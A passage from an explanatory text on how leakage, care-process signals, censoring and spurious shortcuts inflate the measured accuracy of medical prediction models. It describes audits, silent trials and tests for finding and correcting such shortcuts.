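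By May 2024, the list of studies with leakage had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. Most of the fields are medical. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that this is because medical researchers put more effort into checking published work. It also calls the total a vast underestimate, which may well be right, but the list can't be used to estimate what share of all studies have leakage because it covers only fields where somebody looked for it.

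### Why each input is in the record

Once the timing is right, the developers find out why staff recorded each input. For the ward model, the answers might be:

| Input | Why staff recorded it | Available before anyone is worried? |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate from the four-hourly round | Nurses measure it for every patient | Yes |
| Number of breathing-rate checks in the last six hours | Nurses check more often when they are worried | The count exists, but it stays low |
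| Blood count from the morning round | Every patient on the ward has one | Yes, though it may be a day old |
| Lactate result | Doctors order the test when they suspect serious illness | Usually not |
| Request for an intensive-care opinion | A doctor already thinks the patient may need to move | No |

Removing the last two rows would still leave traces of the staff's concern. Yang and colleagues point out that staff who suspect a problem can also take extra physiological measurements. A breathing rate recorded at 3 a.m., between rounds, may be in the record only because a nurse thought the patient looked unwell. The developers could keep only the readings from scheduled rounds and measure how much the model's accuracy drops.

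Developers cannot determine from the data alone why staff ordered a test. Doctors at one hospital may order a lactate test because they are worried, while a protocol at another may trigger the test automatically when a patient's condition changes. Yang and colleagues show that these two processes can produce identical data, and that even a completely transparent model would not reveal which one led to an order. To find out, developers have to read the hospital's protocols and talk to its staff.

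Yang and colleagues also prove that a model can predict an event perfectly, and hours in advance, without ever warning doctors of something they don't already suspect. Write t_alert for the time of the alert, t_order for the first order that shows a doctor's concern, and t_event for the event. Then:

t_event − t_alert = (t_order − t_alert) + (t_event − t_order)

Suppose a worried doctor orders a lactate test at 2 a.m., a model uses the order to send an alert at 3 a.m., and the patient moves to intensive care at 11 a.m. The alert comes eight hours before the transfer but an hour after the doctor's order. If doctors ordered the test for every patient who later deteriorated and for nobody else, the model's AUROC would be 1. This isn't leakage, because the order was already in the record when the model ran.

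To answer their first question, Yang and colleagues want developers to measure a model's accuracy using only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians were concerned, as researchers did for Epic's sepsis model. They also want developers to repeat the test with other plausible signs of concern. Comparing the model with a baseline that uses only care-process features would also help.

Their second question matters because the same order can mean different things in different places. In an example adapted from theirs, half the patients at each of two hospitals deteriorate, and a model uses only whether a doctor has ordered a lactate test:

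| Hospital | Patients who deteriorate and have an order | Other patients who have an order | True risk after an order | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 60% | 75% |

The model learned the 75% figure from equal numbers of patients at hospitals A and B, so the figure is too low for A and too high for B. Doctors at both hospitals order the test for half of their patients, so comparing ordering rates would not reveal the problem. The hospital that plans to use the model has to check it on its own patients.

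### How the label was made

Transfer to intensive care, like a sepsis label, depends on whether staff notice the illness, and also on whether a bed is free. If transfer is the only outcome in the label, an alert for a patient who deteriorates unnoticed and dies on the ward counts as a false alarm. Adding ward deaths and cardiac arrests to the label would capture some of these patients, although the label would still depend partly on care.

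Developers should also check whether any input was used to define the label. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reports that many models identify kidney disease from the same laboratory values that doctors use to define it. *Label leakage unmasked* describes a similar fault in public datasets for autism screening, where a rule converts questionnaire answers into the label and developers then use the same answers as inputs. High accuracy in such studies mostly shows that the model has learned the rule.

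Predicting a transfer is also different from recognising that a patient is deteriorating now. If a developer claims that a model recognises deterioration before staff do, Yang and colleagues want that claim tested against a separate standard. Reviewers would read a patient's record as it stood at successive times, without seeing the model's output or what happened later, and judge whether the patient was already departing from the expected course.

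Suppose the reviewers find no evidence of deterioration at 2 a.m. but do find it at 4 a.m., and the first order that shows a doctor's concern comes at 9 a.m. An alert at 1 a.m. would be a forecast, and one at 3 a.m. would be ambiguous. An alert at 6 a.m. would count as recognising the deterioration three hours before the order, and one at 10 a.m. would be too late.

This would be a fairer test than comparing alerts with transfers, but it would take a lot of expert time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers' evidence may also include measurements that staff took because they were worried. They support their proposal with mathematical arguments and constructed examples but analysed no patient data, so it is unknown whether reviewers would agree with each other or whether hospitals that used the framework would catch more bad models. The distinction between correct timing and independence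 from clinical judgement is still sound, because it follows from how the records are made.

### Models that read the calendar

None of the four concerns directly covers spurious correlations that come from how researchers assembled the dataset. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that affects long-range forecasts. A survival model predicts the time until an event, and can learn from patients whose follow-up ended before the event occurred. Most datasets used to train these models stop on a fixed date, so recent patients have less follow-up than earlier ones.

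Suppose 1% of women who have a mammogram develop breast cancer in each following year, whatever the date of the scan. A dataset that ends in January 2020 has 1,000 scans from January 2014 and 5,000 from January 2019. A researcher tests how well a model predicts cancer within five years:

| Year of scan | Known to develop cancer within five years | Known to be free of cancer after five years | Unknown |
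|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 50 | 950 | 0 |
| 2019 | 50 | 0 | 4,950 |

The test leaves out the women whose outcome is unknown, so every remaining woman with a 2019 scan has cancer. A model that recognised only the year would have an AUROC of 0.75, by the same formula as for the two hospitals with different pneumonia rates. Models can often recognise the year because equipment and imaging protocols change over time.

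Xu and colleagues first tested this on 10,000 artificial patients whose inputs contained the date and random noise, but nothing about their risk. Two of the three kinds of model had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.74 for events within five years. The third, a Cox model (a standard survival method), stayed near chance in this test but had an AUROC of 0.82 in a more realistic simulation. In that simulation, patients who stayed well had their last recorded check-up some time before the dataset ended.

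They then used 25,511 mammograms from 8,702 women, taken between January 2013 and August 2020. They trained one model on outcomes recorded up to August 2020, and another with the same design on the same images but with outcomes up to August 2025. A separate network could identify the year from the image with an AUROC of 0.83. The columns below give AUROCs, first for the scan date alone and then for the model:

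| Cancer within | Date alone, outcomes to 2020 | Model, outcomes to 2020 | Date alone, outcomes to 2025 | Model, outcomes to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 3 years | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

With the shorter follow-up, the model appeared to predict cancer better over longer time horizons, which was a reason for suspicion. The improvement disappeared with five more years of outcomes.

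The two tests also included different women, so the fall from 0.86 to 0.68 does not measure exactly how much the model relied on the date. For more direct evidence, Xu and colleagues compared pairs of women with the same outcome and similar follow-up. The model trained on the shorter records gave the higher risk to the woman with the later scan in 56% to 58% of pairs, compared with 49% for the other model. The effect is modest and was measured in a single group of patients, but it is in the direction Xu and colleagues predicted.

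They recommend that anyone who predicts an event within n years should have at least n years of possible follow-up after the latest scan. Developers who cannot wait can drop the recent patients or predict over a shorter period. In the simpler simulation, dropping recent patients brought the AUROC back to 0.50, but in the more realistic one it was still 0.63. Reweighting the patients helped little in either simulation, because it cannot add the missing recent patients who stayed well for five years. The ward model should be little affected by this problem, since its outcome is known within a day.

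### Auditing a dataset for shortcuts

The year is one of many attributes that a model might read from an input. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present a method called G-AUDIT that ranks such attributes before anyone trains the model itself. It builds on *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced the method's two measures for images. Utility is how much an attribute A, such as the year or the clinic, reveals about the label Y:

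utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is uncertainty, so utility is zero if knowing the attribute does not help predict the label. Detectability is how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the input. An attribute can act as a shortcut only if it is both detectable in the input and useful for predicting the label.

If the attribute affects the disease and the disease changes the image, a network might predict the attribute from signs of the disease, for example a patient's age from signs of cancer. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate networks on the malignant and benign images, so that the networks cannot use the diagnosis to predict the attribute.

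They applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignant or benign as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes describe how the photograph was taken, not the patient. Drenkow and colleagues explain that image size can reveal the type of camera or the clinic. The networks could still detect the original size after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the most likely shortcuts.

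The utility scores look small but are hard to interpret on their own. Drenkow and colleagues therefore added an artificial mark to the images, with about the same utility as the real attributes, and trained a model on them. When they reversed the link between the mark and the diagnosis in the test images, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This drop is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly readable and the link was reversed in every test image.

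A high score marks an attribute as a possible shortcut, but somebody with medical knowledge has to judge whether it is one. Age, for example, may be a legitimate clue to skin cancer. G-AUDIT can also assess only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues claim that it would have automatically found the chest drains that predicted a collapsed lung, but Oakden-Rayner had to label those drains by hand, and without such labels G-AUDIT could not have tested for them.

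### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data but staff do not see its predictions. This tests whether the inputs arrive in time and whether current patients resemble those in the training data. *The silent trial* describes a model that identifies blocked urine flow in infants with swollen kidneys. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in a silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two independent silent datasets.

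For the ward model, a silent trial would also show how many visits the nurse would have to make. But it would not by itself reveal that the model relies on lactate orders, because doctors would order tests as before and the model would still use those orders. The developers would have to compare the time of each alert with the first sign that staff were concerned. Suppose the model flags 60 of the 100 patients who later go to intensive care, but 45 of those alerts come after a doctor has ordered urgent tests. The model would then have given an early warning for only 15 patients. A silent trial is a good time to make this comparison because staff don't see the alerts, so the alerts can't have prompted the orders.

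For the same reason, a silent trial cannot show whether doctors would follow the predictions, whether patients would benefit or how the model would change later records. *AI as an intervention* treats a silent trial as a step before a randomised one. A British hospital service ran a silent trial of software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the service hid the output from radiologists and used the results to adjust the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

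Silent trials do not yet follow a common standard. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found no formal guidance and wide differences in how researchers describe and report these trials. A hospital told that a model "passed" a silent trial should therefore ask which outcome the researchers measured and whether they compared the alerts with doctors' actions.

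### Reporting standards and legal duties

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item reporting checklist from 2024, covers much of the information that these checks need, including a model's intended use, how and when researchers measured each input and the outcome, and what treatment the patients received. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps reviewers judge a prediction study's quality and risk of bias through questions about its patients, inputs, outcome and analysis. Its predecessor, PROBAST, already included a question about whether every input would be available when doctors use the model.

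A clear report does not guarantee a sound model. Researchers could accurately report that a model's inputs included a lactate order from 2 a.m., and readers might still not realize that a doctor was already worried. Yang and colleagues offer their questions as an addition to TRIPOD+AI. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that papers also include a short statement of when each type of input becomes available and how the researchers know this.

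In the United States, the federal HTI-1 rule of 2024 required companies, as a condition of certification for their health-record software, to let customers see information about any predictive tool they supplied with it, such as the tool's intended use, its inputs and how the developers had tested it. The rule set no minimum accuracy and did not require the same disclosures from hospitals that built their own models. In December 2025, the government proposed removing these requirements, so hospitals would be wise to ask for the information in their contracts.

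The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must document where their data came from, examine them for biases that could affect people's health, and state what they assume the data measure. A developer who uses spending as a label for illness would have to state the assumption that spending measures illness. These duties had not yet taken effect as of October 2026.

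## Testing a trained model for shortcuts

Developers have to test a trained model to find out which shortcuts it uses, because checks on the records and inputs show only which ones it could have learned. No single test finds every kind of shortcut, so the right test depends on how the correlation arose.

### External validation

Models often do worse in external validation, which tests them on patients from another hospital or period. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports drops in specificity of up to 24%, which means more false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, stayed above 85% in most of the tests.

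A drop in performance at a new hospital doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, because the new hospital may also have different patients, scanners or imaging protocols. Stable performance doesn't rule out a shortcut either if both hospitals follow the same treatment policy.

Suppose a network detects nothing in a chest X-ray except chest drains. It gives only two scores, so its AUROC is 1/2 + (a − b)/2, where a is the share of patients with a collapsed lung who have a drain and b is the share of other patients who have one:

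| Where researchers test the network | a | b | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training hospital | 80% | 2% | 0.89 |
| A hospital with the same treatment policy | 80% | 2% | 0.89 |
| A hospital that uses drains less often | 50% | 2% | 0.74 |
| New arrivals in an emergency department | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

Results from the second hospital would appear to confirm that the network works, as would results from any other hospital that treats collapsed lungs in the same way. By contrast, a network that recognised only the marks of the training hospitals would fall to 0.50 at any new hospital whose images it could not tell apart.

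To expose a shortcut that comes from treatment, researchers have to choose test patients by their stage of care, for example by using only X-rays taken before the patient had a drain.

Some developers may not run even the simpler test. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, noted that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI and relied on the manufacturer's own assessment.

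### Errors in subgroups

A model can keep its AUROC at a new hospital while its errors shift from one group of patients to another. Researchers can check for this by comparing error rates between groups at the threshold doctors will use.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. The share of enlarged hearts that ordinary networks missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. For some findings, the gap between age groups reached 30 points.

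They also trained a network on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford, to recognise those with no sign of disease. On Stanford X-rays, it wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at about the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women. Reporting only the overall result of the external test would have hidden most of this.

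Comparisons like these require someone to have recorded the groups. If nobody has, researchers can search for failing subgroups automatically:

1. They run the model on the test images and save its embedding of each one.
2. A clustering program groups images with similar embeddings.
3. They compare the error rate in each cluster with the overall rate.
4. Someone with medical knowledge looks through the worst clusters to find out what the images have in common.

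Cajas and colleagues tested HBAC, a clustering method in their toolkit ShortKit-ML, on artificial embeddings in which two groups of people differed by a known amount. With 1,000 people, HBAC never detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. It detected a difference of 0.5 in half the runs and a difference of 0.8 or more in all of them.

A real shortcut may be harder to find than these artificial differences. If a network cannot detect a collapsed lung when there is no drain, it may give that X-ray nearly the same embedding as a healthy one. The missed cases would then be scattered among thousands of healthy patients instead of forming a cluster. Searching many clusters also produces false alarms. Among 100 clusters with no real problem, about five will look significantly worse at the usual 5% level, so researchers should confirm any finding on new patients.

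Confirming a gap between groups does not establish its cause. A disease may look different in different groups, as hair loss does in women and men, or the labels may be less accurate for one group.

### Removing or altering inputs

A more direct test is to change the suspected shortcut and see whether the prediction changes, as researchers did with surgical ink and the left and right markers on X-rays. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, tried this on networks that they had deliberately given a shortcut. In the training data, they added a mark to some images from a single class, such as melanoma. They then measured accuracy on test images without the mark, and again after adding it to test images from every class:

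| Images | Added mark | Accuracy without the mark | Accuracy with the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Black circle, as from a microscope | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Digestive tract | Timestamp | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Chest X-rays | Extra brightness | 0.81 | 0.44 |

The networks relied on the marks. The experiment demonstrates the test well, but it was an easy case because the researchers knew exactly what to add. A developer would test brightness only if they had already thought of it as a possible shortcut.

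Removing an input can also give misleading results. If a developer covers part of an X-ray with a grey square, the image is unlike any the network was trained on, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Pathak and colleagues list such artefacts among the limits of this method, along with the amount of computation it requires.

Developers can blank out an input in the hospital records used for testing to see whether a model depends on it, or retrain the model without that input to see how well it predicts from the others. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.85. When the developers blank out all lactate orders in the test data, the AUROC falls to 0.70, so the model depends on those orders. When they retrain the model without lactate orders, the AUROC returns to 0.84. The AUROC can't show whether the orders added little to legitimate information in the other inputs or the retrained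 model is using another trace of the doctors' suspicion, such as extra blood-pressure checks.

The simplest test for a model that answers written questions about images is to leave out the images. Pathak and colleagues include visual question answering among the fields where models have guessed answers from the form of the question. Suppose a model correctly answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions about X-rays, and 600 without seeing the X-rays. Random guessing would get about 250 right. Most of the model's apparent skill at reading X-rays could then come from the wording of the questions or from knowledge of which diseases are common.

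This result would show that the questions are a poor test, but the model might still use the X-ray when it has one, even for questions it could answer without one. To find out, researchers could swap in an X-ray for which the correct answer is different. If the model keeps giving the original answer, it is not using the X-ray on that question.

### Generated counterfactual images

Some features are hard to edit by hand. Nobody can physically change a patient's age or sex and take the X-ray again. Researchers can instead use a generative model, a program that creates images, to produce a counterfactual version of the same picture with one attribute changed. They then calculate the average change in the prediction:

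effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the original image and xᵢ′ is the changed one. Suppose erasing the drain from 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs lowers the average predicted probability from 90% to 60%, while erasing a random strip of the same size lowers it only to 88%. Most of the 30-point fall would then be due to the drain, not the editing.

Pathak and colleagues describe a similar use for brain scans, in which a generative model produced versions of each scan with different demographic attributes. They report that classifiers have also become more robust when trained on plausible counterfactuals. They warn that the method takes substantial resources, needs supervision to produce realistic images and may miss hidden shortcuts.

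The generative model can also learn the same spurious correlation as the model under test. If nearly every drain in its training images appeared beside a collapsed lung, it might re-inflate the lung when it erases the drain. The predicted probability of a collapsed lung would then fall even if the diagnostic network had never used drains. A radiologist who doesn't know which images were edited should therefore check that the disease is still visible. Photographing the same mole before and after adding ink avoids this problem, but works only for marks that researchers can add to a real patient.

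### Encoding an attribute and using it

To check whether a network's internal features contain information about an attribute such as age, researchers freeze the trained network and fit a simple model, called a probe, that predicts the attribute from those features. If the probe succeeds, the features contain that information, but the network's diagnosis may not depend on it.

Suppose a network looks for an effusion, which is fluid around the lung, and its last layer contains two numbers. The first, z₁, reflects how much fluid is visible, and the second, z₂, reflects bone density, which tends to fall with age. The score is:

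score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

If w₂ is zero, a probe can still estimate age from z₂, even though bone density then has no effect on the score. The probe might also get some information about age from z₁, because older patients have effusions more often.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, devised a test of whether encoding matters. They change how strongly a network encodes an attribute and see whether its errors change too:

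1. They attach a second output to the network, which predicts the patient's age from the same features as the diagnosis.
2. During training, they let this output push the features towards containing more information about age, or reverse the push so that they contain less.
3. They train many versions, with 25 strengths of push and five random starting points for each, which makes 125 networks.
4. They measure each network's encoding of age with a probe. A larger average error in years means weaker encoding.
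5. They measure how much each network's error rates vary with age.
6. They discard networks with an AUROC below 0.8 and test whether encoding and unequal errors rise and fall together in the rest.

For step 5, they fit one logistic curve to the predictions for patients with the condition and another to those for patients without it. The measure of unfairness, s, is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring their direction. It is zero if error rates show no steady trend with age. Over Δ years, performance changes by a factor of about:

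e^(s·Δ)

With s = 0.02, this is a change of 22% per decade.

Brown and colleagues applied the test to effusions in the NIH chest X-rays, where patients with an effusion were on average only about three years older than those without one. They left out some patients to create one training set with a larger age difference and another with almost none. The last column is the rank correlation between the probe's error and s. A negative value means that networks with weaker encoding of age had more equal error rates, which is the sign of a shortcut.

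| Training data | Average age difference | AUROC of the ordinary network | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The test correctly gave a strong signal for the biased data and none for the balanced data. The biased data also gave the highest AUROC, so a developer choosing a network by AUROC would have picked the one with the strongest shortcut.

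The same experiment gives the clearest evidence that a model can encode age without relying on it as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues compared networks from which probes could predict age with nearly the same error, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data, but by 47% in those trained on biased data.

In networks that detect enlarged hearts, error rates again differed more between racial groups when the networks encoded race more strongly. Some of the 125 versions had more equal error rates than the original with no loss of AUROC, so the test also produced better candidates for use.

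Brown and colleagues' example of unfairness without a shortcut is less convincing. A neural network for skin conditions recognised acne less often in older patients, and people with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients. The correlation was −0.18 with a p-value of 0.07, so they concluded that a shortcut was not the main cause. But for effusions they had counted a correlation of −0.22, with a p-value of 0.02, as evidence of a shortcut. The two results are too similar to support opposite conclusions, so it would be safer to call the acne result inconclusive.

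Shortcut testing also needs a recorded attribute, enough patients in each group and the ability to retrain the network many times. A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't retrain it. The method can detect a shortcut but does not measure how much harm it does. Brown and colleagues use their own definition of a shortcut, an effect of the attribute that makes errors less equal between groups without considerably improving performance. This definition allows for the fact that age affects the risk of many diseases.

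Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared networks trained on the same data to recognise X-rays without disease. They found a correlation of 0.82 between how well a probe could predict age and how unequal the errors were. This is compatible with the results of Brown and colleagues, who found a similar pattern within their biased dataset. But the amount of encoding is a poor guide when researchers compare networks trained on different data, or have only one network.

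### Heat maps and internal concepts

The tests described so far require either a suspected shortcut, such as age or a chest drain, or a cluster of errors. Explanation methods might find shortcuts that nobody has thought of. For example, a heat map shows how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. If it highlights the corner of an X-ray instead of the lung, something is probably wrong.

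Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 that explanations of a model's predictions often don't reveal shortcuts unless someone already suspects them. Pahde and colleagues are more optimistic. They compare the explanations for many images to find unusual ones, rather than expecting a person to spot the problem in single heat maps.

One method groups the heat maps of all images that a network classified as melanoma. This exposed the added black circle, because it was always in the same place. It missed the rulers, because they lay at different positions and angles and so their heat maps did not group together. The researchers then grouped the images by the network's internal features that contributed to the prediction, regardless of where those features appeared in the image, and the images with rulers formed a cluster.

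Other shortcuts needed other methods. The added timestamps did not always stand out, because the network used them so often that doing so looked normal. The extra brightness in chest X-rays was hard to find by grouping the network's internal features but easy to find by grouping images.

Pahde and colleagues found every shortcut they considered, but they had planted some of them, and others, such as rulers and skin markers, were already well known in these datasets. This is strong evidence that the methods can recover a known shortcut, but weaker evidence that a developer would recognise one without knowing about it in advance. One of the unusual groups of features responded to a bluish tint, which might come from the lighting or from the mole itself. The researchers acknowledge that a medical expert has to decide whether such behaviour is valid.

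Explanations are more clearly useful once someone has found a few examples. Pahde and colleagues take images with and without a ruler and fit a linear classifier to the network's internal activations. This gives a direction h, called a concept activation vector, that points from images without rulers towards images with them. For any new image x, with activations a(x), they calculate:

ruler score = h · a(x)

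A person checks the images with the highest scores, corrects their labels and fits the direction again. This process found rulers in the skin images and pacemakers in the chest X-rays that earlier annotators had missed. A developer could use the same method to label chest drains after finding a few dozen by hand, and then compare the model's error rates on images with and without a drain.

The direction can also help correct a network. One method retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to h. This raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.76 on test images with the black circle added and barely changed accuracy on images without it. Another method removes the direction from the network's activations without retraining. It also improved accuracy on marked images, but lowered accuracy on unmarked images of the digestive tract from 0.97 to 0.83, probably because the direction also carried useful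 information.

A third correction, which penalises the network for using the part of the image that contains the mark, shows why heat maps are a poor measure of success. Accuracy on the marked skin images rose from 0.28 to 0.51, but the share of the heat map on the mark only fell from 55% to 53%.

### When detection methods disagree

Cajas and colleagues suggest running many detection methods and counting how many raise an alarm. On artificial embeddings, requiring alarms from at least seven of 12 methods eliminated false alarms, even though three of the methods always raise an alarm. A moderate difference between groups, of 0.5 standard deviations, was enough for seven or eight methods to raise an alarm.

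The rule works less well on real X-rays. Only five or six of 13 methods detected the patient's sex in the Boston images, so requiring seven would have missed it, even though a probe could identify sex almost perfectly from one model's embeddings. Counting how many methods agree gives a precise result and a false alarm equal weight.

The evidence about race is particularly weak. The probes did not detect race in either collection, but some other methods did. Cajas and colleagues think this is because the embeddings contain race in a more complicated form that a simple probe cannot detect. But of the five methods that most often raised an alarm on X-rays, three always raise one. A fourth always did so on artificial embeddings of 512 numbers, and at least one of the real models produces embeddings of 768. The evidence that the embeddings contain race therefore comes mainly from HBAC.

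Yang, Zhang and colleagues did find information about race in networks trained on the Boston X-rays, using a linear probe. They used different networks and hundreds of thousands of images, whereas Cajas and colleagues used about 1,500. The probes in the smaller study may therefore have failed because there was too little data, and not because the networks encoded race in a hidden, complicated way.

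The toolkit can still help developers spot possible shortcuts. When two methods disagree, a developer should check how each method behaves on data with no shortcut, then alter the inputs or run a shortcut test to see whether the model's predictions depend on the attribute.

### Testing a correction

After removing a shortcut, developers need a test set in which the old correlation no longer helps. Müller and Berens created one by reversing the correlation. They trained networks to detect effusions on a set of CheXpert images in which 95% came from either patients of one sex with an effusion or patients of the other sex without one. In the test set, 95% of the images had the opposite pairing. They did the same for eye scans, with an artificial filter in place of sex.

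They compared several corrections. Rebalancing repeats the rare combinations during training until sex no longer predicts the disease. Adversarial training adds an output that tries to predict sex and rewards the network for making it fail. The other methods split the network's features into one part for the disease, z₁, and another for sex, z₂. This is called feature disentanglement. Training then minimises:

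prediction loss + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

Here D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and λ sets the weight given to D. The last column below shows how often a simple classifier identified the patient's sex from the disease features, where 50% is chance.

| Correction | AUROC, original chest X-ray test | AUROC, reversed chest X-ray test | AUROC, reversed eye-scan test | Sex identified from disease features |
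|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |

Without a correction, the network did worse than chance on the reversed chest X-rays. Rebalancing, the simplest method, recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Mutual information performed equally well but took 52 minutes to train, compared with three minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

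Maximum mean discrepancy may have performed poorly because it measures whether two sets of numbers have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. If z₂ were an exact copy of z₁, the penalty would be close to zero even though each part would completely determine the other.

Models with similar AUROCs can retain different amounts of information about an attribute such as sex. On the reversed chest X-rays, rebalancing alone gave an AUROC of 0.84 and adding distance correlation gave 0.85, but sex was much easier to identify from the features after rebalancing alone. Müller and Berens treat this as a weakness. By Brown and colleagues' reasoning, the remaining information would matter only if the model used it for diagnosis, and the AUROC of 0.84 suggests that it used little. The information could matter more if someone later trained a new classifier on the same features.

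The benchmark tests one known shortcut at a time. The corrections generally helped less when the correlation in the training data was weaker. Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to another shortcut after developers remove the first.

A correction that works at one hospital can fail at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, some in the ordinary way and others with five methods meant to improve robustness or make errors more equal. On held-out Boston patients, some of these methods closed the gap between age groups in how often the networks missed an enlarged heart, with similar AUROCs.

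They then tested the networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher one elsewhere, but this was not reliably true of equal errors. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute:

- For effusions and age, networks with more equal errors in Boston almost always had more equal errors elsewhere (a correlation of 0.98).
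- In five combinations, the correlation was negative. For collapsed lungs compared by sex and race together, it was −0.50, so the networks that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.
- In three more, it was positive but weak.

A developer who picked the network with the smallest gap in Boston could therefore have made the errors less equal at the next hospital. On average, Yang, Zhang and colleagues got better results elsewhere by picking the network that encoded the least information about the attribute, as long as its AUROC was still good. This rule is sensible when a developer has no data from the new hospital, but the finding is an average over 42 comparisons, so the rule may not work in every one.

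Adversarial training also gave the most equal errors at new hospitals in their study, but on the reversed chest X-rays in Müller and Berens's benchmark, it did much worse than rebalancing. The first study measured how equal the errors were and the benchmark measured AUROC, so a hospital can't choose a correction from either ranking alone.

Making error rates more equal between groups can also worsen calibration. For X-rays with no sign of disease, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that networks with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups had larger gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85). If doctors base treatment on the predicted probability, as they do with a 10% threshold for statins, the corrected network could lead them to overtreat one group and undertreat another. A hospital should therefore repeat the subgroup and calibration tests on its own patients after any correction.

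### Which test suits which shortcut

The table matches the tests to the kinds of shortcut in the earlier cases. It also includes two faults in the outcome and the label that most tests of a trained model cannot detect.

| Shortcut or fault | Test most likely to reveal it | Test that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Marks of one hospital or scanner | External validation, with a separate AUROC for each hospital | A random split of pooled images |
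| Chest drains, ink and other treatment marks | Adding or removing the mark, or comparing patients with and without it | External validation where doctors treat patients the same way |
| Brightness and other changes to the whole image | Altering the whole image, or grouping many explanations | Cropping, or looking at single heat maps |
| Age, sex or race | Shortcut testing together with error rates for each group | A probe that shows only that the network encodes the attribute |
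| A subgroup that nobody recorded | Clustering, followed by expert review | Error rates for recorded groups |
| The wording of a question about an image | Leaving out the image or swapping it | Overall accuracy |
| Doctors' orders | Using only predictions made before the first order | External validation where doctors order the same tests |
| Treatment that lowers the recorded risk, as with asthma | Inspecting an additive model, or testing on patients under a different treatment policy | External validation under the same treatment policy |
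| A label that depends on spending or access to care | Comparing predictions with a separate measure of illness | Any test that uses the same label |
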